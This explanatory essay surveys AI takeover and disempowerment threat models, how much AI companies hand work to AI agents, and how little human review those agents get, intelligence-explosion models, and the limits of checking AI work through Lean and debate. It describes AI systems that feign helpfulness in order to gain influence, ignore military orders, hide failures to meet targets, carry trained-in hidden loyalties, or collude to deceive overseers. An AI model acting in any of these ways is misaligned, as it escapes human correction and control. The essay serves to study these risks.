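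Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work instead, firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. A state funded by taxes gains from educating its citizens, and it needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil show what can happen when this dependence weakens. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, while the rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put many more governments in this position. It could also replace soldiers, which oil money cannot do.

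Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI-made media has a similar drawback, because it gives the state more power over what citizens see and hear.

Proponents of this view distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Early signs could be misleading, because wages might rise for years before they collapse. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because firms that kept people in charge could lose customers to firms that didn't.

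### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

Paul Christiano described a related decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign can learn by trial and error what persuades a man to vote for its candidate, but he can't learn that way whether he should. He argues that AI will make people much better at reaching measurable goals, so those goals will increasingly shape society.

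For example, an AI that runs a police force might have a target of reducing complaints and reported crime. It could meet the target by hiding the force's failures and discouraging people from complaining. People would notice and choose a better target, perhaps many times. But eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without other AI systems, which would have measurable targets of their own. Meanwhile, people would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

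In his second scenario, people lose control suddenly. Training tries out a vast number of ways of thinking, and some may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would do well in training, because seeming helpful is a good way to gain influence. They would stay useful until society depended so much on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then start a chain of failures, and the systems would gain more by controlling what came next than by continuing to cooperate. The loss of control could also be quiet, if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it. Christiano adds that if people fix small failures promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

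The slow scenario requires only badly chosen targets, while the sudden one requires systems that seek influence, which makes it similar to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Christiano attributes both to a failure to make AI do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose their influence even if every system did what its user intended.

Christiano's slow scenario also requires AI to spread widely before it becomes very powerful. He wrote in 2019 that if progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the usual story of a sudden takeover. This may be why he warned in 2026 about a takeover within three years.

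### Handoff inside AI companies

AI companies are already delegating a great deal of their own work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, collects the companies' statements about this. It defines "handoff" as the process by which a company gives AI agents the work of AI research, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions, until no person is involved.

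People have gone furthest in handing over work to AI. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 working days of agent effort for every human working day.

People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic says its AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in a thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most one in a million. OpenAI passes between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions to a person, judging by its figures.

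These numbers cover only dedicated safety review, and engineers also look at what agents produce when they use it. The bigger concern is that people mostly see what other AI systems have selected and summarised for them. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively tested the summarising and human-review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly tests screeners by showing images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray displays.

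Even a correct warning may not stop an agent quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, they would need almost two years to get through 5,000 flags, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

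People still make most of the important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task after a general request, while people supervise and approve the result. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little beyond the overall direction.

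Companies have a strong incentive to keep handing work to AI, because people become the slowest part of a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. The project now takes 10.9 days, ten of which are human work. Giving AI half of that human work cuts the total to about six days, and giving it the rest cuts the total to one. Each step hands over five days of human work, but the first makes the project less than twice as fast, while the second makes it about six times as fast. The final human checks are therefore the most tempting to remove. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for people.

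The figures still don't show that people are losing power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that someone who has AI write all their code may be more powerful as a result. A better measure would be the number of decisions people can still understand and reverse, but companies publish much less about that.

### When a few people keep control

Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI at Forethought, doubts that this process would take power from everyone. In his self-described rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that workers would lose their wages, but owners would keep their capital and AI could invest it for them. The heads of leading companies and governments could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose power, and this group is small enough to agree on a way to prevent it. If developers solve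 alignment, Davidson thinks a small group is more likely to gain extreme power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered this kind of argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. These cases show that ownership and office don't guarantee lasting power. But the aristocrats lost out to other people who owned the factories, whereas Davidson expects today's owners to own the AI as well.

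A small group could also seize power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to do it. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan the coup, hack their opponents and design weapons.

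Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, add that an intelligence explosion could turn a country's modest military lead into a decisive one. People with secret access to advanced systems could also use them to target key officials with highly effective persuasion. But the technology might spread quickly enough for others to keep up.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, worries about both dangers. In September 2026, he said that whoever controlled an "army of superintelligences" could control the country. Even if the companies stayed in control, he said, it would be the most extreme concentration of power in history (Burg and Jekielek, 2026, *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*). He had earlier told 80,000 Hours that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their best few systems, roughly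 ten minds would decide almost everything. Nobody yet knows how to choose those minds' values. As an alternative, his group proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040 (summarised by Rodriguez and Cox). The two countries would use the time to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible.

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* gives a reason to doubt that rulers could do without people. AI can watch officials or replace them, but for the foreseeable future it needs engineers to run it, and the engineers could betray the ruler too. This dependence on engineers would make a coup harder, though a ruler could choose and reward a few hundred engineers much more carefully than an army.

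### How superhuman ability changes both dangers

While AI is at human level, people could take back the work they had delegated. A tax office that had automated its inspections could hire inspectors again and train them from its old records. This would be slow and expensive, and would get harder over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in skills they think AI will make obsolete, so those skills could start to disappear before AI has fully taken over the work.

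With superhuman systems, people might have no earlier skill to recover. If an AI ran an electricity grid in a way no engineer could follow, people could turn it off only by returning to a simpler grid that might supply much less power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats this kind of dependence as the default outcome. It predicts that people would keep giving superintelligent systems more power even if those systems were aligned with their users, and that humanity would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. Davidson replies that handing decisions to a well-aligned, more competent AI could be good for people, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. But people would need to be confident that the AI was aligned before they gave up the ability to reverse its decisions.

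The risk of concentrated power depends on whether the owner still directs the system. An owner of human-level copies could read their plans, test their loyalty and replace the ones that failed. The copies would be dangerous in his hands, since police don't need to be geniuses to suppress a protest. But his opponents could understand what the copies were doing and might have similar copies of their own.

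A superintelligence would give its owner far more power if he could direct it, perhaps enough that no one could effectively oppose him. But he might not be able to tell whether he could direct it, and as argued earlier, misusing a system requires controlling it. If he didn't control it, he would be like the military leaders in Christiano's example, who still had their titles but whose army ignored them. If he had already replaced his human officials, he would also have removed the people best placed to help him regain control.

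### Whether people could stop delegating

The simplest objection is that people can change their minds. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People organise against technologies they fear, and governments sometimes change course. He borrows the idea that a technology makes something possible but people decide whether to do it. But he also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the AI itself does.

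*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* describes one such system in China, Zero Trust, which searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored objected, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. This supports Jedlička, but also Kulveit and colleagues, because the officials could resist only while the government still needed them.

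Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. The main objection is competition. Christiano expected that some states might slow down but would then fall behind economically and militarily. A company that kept its human reviewers would face the same problem if its rivals removed theirs. Davidson thinks the few leading companies and states could still reach an agreement, because they deal with each other repeatedly and governments can regulate companies. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of society to AI but thought that avoiding it would probably require the whole industry to act differently.

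Law could help by requiring humans to make certain decisions, so that no company gained an advantage by handing them to AI. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machines. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as starting large training runs, deploying new models internally and shutting agents down.

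But a legal duty to decide doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. A manager who receives hundreds of proposals a day from a system that is nearly always right may approve them all. Pistillo and colleagues would test for this by including deliberately bad proposals and counting how many of them the manager rejects. Regulators would also need information from inside the companies, which now disclose it voluntarily and in different ways. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted.

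Such a law would work best for a few large decisions that a regulator can identify, such as the release of a model. It would do less about the slow decline Kulveit and colleagues describe, which consists of millions of small choices that nobody would think to regulate. And it would protect people from superhuman systems only if the official approving a proposal could tell whether it was good.

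## How long AI would stay near human level

Plans to use human-level AI to make its successors safe work only if the human-level stage lasts long enough. Ten years would give people time to find out how these systems fail, train inspectors, write rules and replace the rules that don't work. If the stage lasts only six months, developers may replace each system before anyone has finished studying it.

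A short stage would also give people less time to make decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. President Kennedy would then have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a very different and much riskier course.

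### Good's argument

The idea that this stage could be very short goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

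I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion started with a machine already far above human level. Newer versions start earlier, with AIs that match skilled human researchers and can improve AI quickly because there are so many copies of them. If these versions are right, human-level AIs could end the human-level stage themselves by building more capable systems.

But a machine that can design a better machine doesn't necessarily start an explosion. Suppose the first improvement makes the system 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The system keeps improving forever but never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also disputes Good's "unquestionably", because the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if research runs short of something AI can't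 supply. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued, partly for the first of these reasons, that the case for an explosion rests on implausibly strong assumptions about growth. Whether he is right depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the AI workforce grows.

### When progress would speed up

Chan and colleagues compare these two rates with a model from the economics of innovation. They assume that AI already does all AI research and that the number of chips stays the same, so all progress comes from better software:

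dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Since AI does the research, better software also provides more research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

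dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, c × A^(λ−β). Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies this rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, shows which effect is stronger. The growth rate rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

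For their main example, Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three fields of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The pace is more than ten times the original one after nine doublings, which take

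4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

The λ in this example is higher than Ord and others usually assume. They take it to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace, and a newly automated workforce of millions would presumably start faster, which would shorten the time.

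The value of r matters much more. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. The table shows how long nine doublings would take for different values of r, keeping β and the length of the first doubling the same as in the example.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
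|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 76% | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 53% | 0.8 years |

The estimates of r could also be too high or too low. The data come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more computing power. That would make r too high for a period with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make r too low.

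### More copies or better systems

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. Developers could use this improvement to run about 10 billion AI researchers instead of 20 million, or to train better systems, perhaps even a superintelligence, on the same chips.

When better software halves the cost of running a copy, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so research labour doubles. When it halves the cost of training, developers get a more capable system instead. For their model, Chan and colleagues have to assume that this is also worth twice as many researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". Ord argues that models built on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He sees them as something of a lower limit on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

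Cunningham and colleagues collected figures that allow a rough check of this assumption. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. One extra point seems to be worth about as much as running 16 to 35% more copies. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so it would be worth about as much as running two to four times as many copies. Chan and colleagues' assumption is at the bottom of that range, so making systems better may speed up research more than their model allows. This evidence is weak because the comparison between points and copies comes from older studies that used different tasks. If the comparison holds, developers would have a strong incentive to build smarter systems even if they could get by with more copies of the ones they had.

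Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the idea that enough copies can always replace ability. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress:

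- capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all;
- efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

In his model, an explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but progress is still limited by the tasks people have to do. Improving only capability lets AI do more kinds of task, but the same computing power must cover all of them.

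Tadepalli estimates progress in capability using METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The time horizon on METR's tests has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as those tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He estimates progress in efficiency mainly from how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen.

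Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

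This suggests that AI may learn to do most research tasks long before there are enough cheap copies to cause an explosion, which would lengthen the human-level stage. But the model can't show when that stage would end. In the model, a system with better research judgement than any person is only a more efficient worker, and some work always remains for people. Smarter systems could therefore shorten the stage in ways the model doesn't include.

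### What could slow the research down

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If extra labour can't make up for the shortage, a hundred times as many AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

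Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power as chips got cheaper relative to wages. They used this to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. A value above 1 means it largely can, and a value below 1 means a shortage of computing power eventually holds up progress. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. They then assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The estimate fell to about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. Better software wouldn't remove this limit, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion.

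The two results point in opposite directions and rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, and they acknowledge that their second result could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for its final training runs in 2024. The two figures may not count the same things, but they show how little outsiders know about how companies divide their computing power. Chan and colleagues add that developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI researchers might get better at this.

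Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a discovery takes ten steps and each depends on the one before, ten thousand researchers can't do all ten at once. Faster AI copies would speed up the thinking but not the experiments between steps. Chan and colleagues warn that their model may fail for very large workforces, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell on the limits of doing sequential research in parallel. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

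Training a new model is probably the longest of these waits, and it can take three months or more. In the example with r = 1.39, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Developers could achieve that pace only by improving a model without training a new one from scratch, or by making training much faster. Without any delays, the equation also gives infinitely good software after about 19 months, a sign that it stops being accurate before then.

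Ord shows that this impossible result depends on ignoring the "generation time", the time it takes for one system to produce an improved successor. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, so quality can't become infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by adding a fixed delay to the equation used by Chan and colleagues. Growth can still be extremely fast. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, the total number of doublings so far would eventually double about every six months.

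Ord thinks a likely course is for AI research to speed up until the time between generations can't get any shorter, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. This may be easier to manage than an explosion without limit, but AI might not stay near human level any longer. If developers release a new generation only every three months, each could be much more capable than the last, and people might never see the systems in between. Ord warns that such jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

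Progress may also be uneven. AI can quickly learn tasks that a computer can score, such as making code run faster, by trying many solutions and keeping those that work. In biology, learning may depend on slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities needed for AI research from the broad ones needed elsewhere, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate by themselves. AI might then surpass humans at programming and hacking while still near human level at medicine or running a company. People would have longer to adapt in some areas, but not in the ones that matter most for keeping AI systems contained.

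Progress in one narrow area can also run out. If a program already uses its chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, even perfect optimisation can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the research process until another part holds back the whole. A spurt could easily look like the beginning of an explosion.

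### How much AI speeds up research now

Measures of how much research AI does are rising quickly, but they don't show how much faster the research is going. Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's new code and led about a quarter of its AI research by August, but the pace of progress could still have less than doubled, for example if the remaining work takes people as long as before. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean they made eight times as many discoveries, and AI may write longer programs for the same job.

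Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the effect on progress more directly. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, though it may not be enough. The condition multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1:

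- the return on research, which is about 1 if research effort and the efficiency of AI software both roughly triple each year;
- the effect of better software on AI capability, which is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch index;
- the effect of AI capability on research productivity, which is the hardest to measure.

The third number would therefore have to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the effect has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but has been getting stronger.

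The 9% could easily be wrong, because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on an early version of its Mythos model gives a figure of about four times. The 15% threshold is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. If research effort were growing fivefold a year while the pace of software progress stayed the same, the return on research would fall to about 0.7 and the threshold would rise to about 23%.

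This is consistent with Tadepalli's finding that an explosion is about as likely as not in his simulations. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps enough to sustain an acceleration, while Tadepalli asks whether recent trends, if they continued, would eventually be fast enough. AI could fall short of the threshold today and cross it within a few years.

### What data would settle the question

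Most of the missing data is inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to require the leading companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, how quickly their software is getting more efficient, and what share of research advances AI produces. Tadepalli would start with the rate of efficiency growth in the most advanced models. Learning that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Ord would add generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

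Companies could also run experiments to test directly whether labour and computing power can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of both, though they admit this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour, and cheapest to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

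Even good data of this kind would be of little help in predicting how far an acceleration would go. Ord warns that nobody can tell from a limited period of growth whether that growth will end in an explosion. If software improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its progress is accelerating, but it might still level off soon afterwards.

The data would also not show how far superintelligence is from human-level AI. Suppose the gap is as large as the one between GPT-2, which was barely coherent, and GPT-4, released about four years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4's training used 100,000 to a million times as much effective computing power as GPT-2's, or 17 to 20 doublings. In the example with r = 1.39, better software alone would close that gap in about 19 months. If each doubling took a steady 4.5 months, it would take six to seven and a half years,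 or about three and a half to four if the computing power used for training also kept growing as it has since 2010.

If the gap were only a hundredfold, ordinary progress in software and chips would close it in less than two years. The human-level stage could therefore be short even without an intelligence explosion, though nobody has yet found a way to measure the gap.

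## Whether people can check work they could not do themselves

A longer human-level stage is useful only if people can tell good work from bad while it lasts. They don't always have to be as capable as whoever did the work, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Checking can be quicker for machines too. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

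When checking is this much easier than finding, people can safely use ideas they would never have had themselves. But checking gets harder as work gets longer, because one bad step can ruin everything after it. A reviewer who judges each step of an argument correctly 99.5% of the time has a 37% chance of judging all 200 steps correctly. Matters of judgement have no agreed test, so someone reviewing a plan for reforming the courts needs to know almost as much about courts as its author. Other work can be tested only when it is too late. A pension reform may take thirty years to show its effects, and by then millions of people will have retired under it.

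The OpenAI team whose model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that the tasks of future systems "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

Checking is hardest when the work has been made to look right, because a saboteur can put the flaw where no reviewer will look, while honest mistakes can fall anywhere. AI can also produce convincing errors without any intent to deceive. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. They found that systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review (The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*). A newer internal model at OpenAI did better, but experts later rejected one proof that the company had been confident in (Digital Watch's *OpenAI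 model revises proof claim*).

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average.

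Some of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. If the code runs without errors and nobody has added an unproved assumption, the theorem is true as stated. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. With one main result per family, a computer has checked about 156 results, leaving about 216 unchecked by machine. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

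A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the error had also undermined. OpenAI revised another 14 (Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*). The low withdrawal rate, three out of 722, reflects only problems that somebody noticed within a day. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and a few to have possibly serious errors (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

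The volume alone makes the unformalised results hard to check. If a specialist needed a week for each of the 216 families, checking them all would take one person more than four years, while the model would have used less than a month of computing. A hundred specialists could finish in a little over two weeks, but they would need the relevant expertise and would have to put their own research aside. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

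Some manuscripts were also hard to follow. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

Lean solves less of this than it seems to, because it can't show whether a result is new or important. When OpenAI announced ten other results earlier in the year, experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used existing ideas without properly citing them. Lean also can't show that the written proof is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals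 (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September, a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model wrote a correct proof and the code ran, so a reader could have wrongly concluded that the original proof was correct.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution to the problem from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). So mathematicians can be fairly confident of the theorem, but they still have to check every argument in the paper that they want to reuse.

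In late October, OpenAI claimed another major result, a proof that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct.

### Which safety questions are like theorems

Lean can check proofs only of precise statements, but some safety questions can be stated precisely. Programmers can state exactly what it means for a program never to read another program's memory, or for a lock never to open without the right key. An AI far more able than any programmer could write both the program and the proof, and people could rely on the result without trusting the AI or following its reasoning. They would still have to read the statement carefully to see what it leaves out. For example, a proof that a server always rejects wrong passwords doesn't protect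 against an employee giving away the right one.

Other safety questions, such as whether a new training method makes a model lie less, can be tested by experiment, as in the automated safety research of 2026, but can't be settled by proof. The experimental results cover only the situations somebody thought to test.

The most important question about takeover is whether a system would still behave well once it could succeed. Nobody knows how to state this question in Lean, and a realistic test would require giving the system a chance to take over. Experts therefore have to judge the evidence themselves, as they do with the unformalised manuscripts. They are in a worse position than mathematicians, because mathematicians agree on what counts as an error and a wrong proof does no harm while they check it.

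### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight tries to extend what people can check by giving them AI assistance. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a program of 100,000 lines is safe to run. One version would work like this:

1. AI assistants each examine part of the program and report specific faults, with the lines where they occur.
2. Other assistants try to refute these reports, which removes many false alarms.
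3. A person settles the remaining disagreements by reading the lines or running a test.
4. The developer uses the verdicts to train both the system that wrote the program and the assistants, which then help to judge the next, more capable system.

Bastounis and his co-authors used something like this to check the Navier–Stokes paper. They suspected that one lemma didn't match its Lean version and asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. In under three and a half minutes, it found the change from four derivatives to five and gave the lines of code responsible. They could then compare two short passages instead of searching the whole repository. But they had already chosen the lemma, and they would have learned much less if the model had found nothing wrong.

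Debate is a form of scalable oversight that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. It sets two AI systems against each other, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the version tested by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, it works as follows:

1. Two models receive the same question and opposite answers to defend.
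2. They argue for three rounds, and each can read everything said so far.
3. A weaker model, which can't see the source material, reads the exchange and picks a winner.

The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because an opponent needs to show the judge only one flaw. Irving gave Reed the example of Lyndon Johnson as majority leader of the US Senate. Johnson could decide when to call a vote, so he waited in the chamber until enough opponents had stepped out. Most senators didn't notice what he was doing, but an equally skilled rival could have explained it to them in a sentence, and they could have changed the rule.

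Some lies would take much longer to expose. If refuting a false claim about a new organism required 1,000 pages of unfamiliar biology, a judge might have to choose between the debaters by their style. Debate also fails if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues leave out of their experiment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated despite instructions to work alone, so developers can't assume that debaters will stay opponents.

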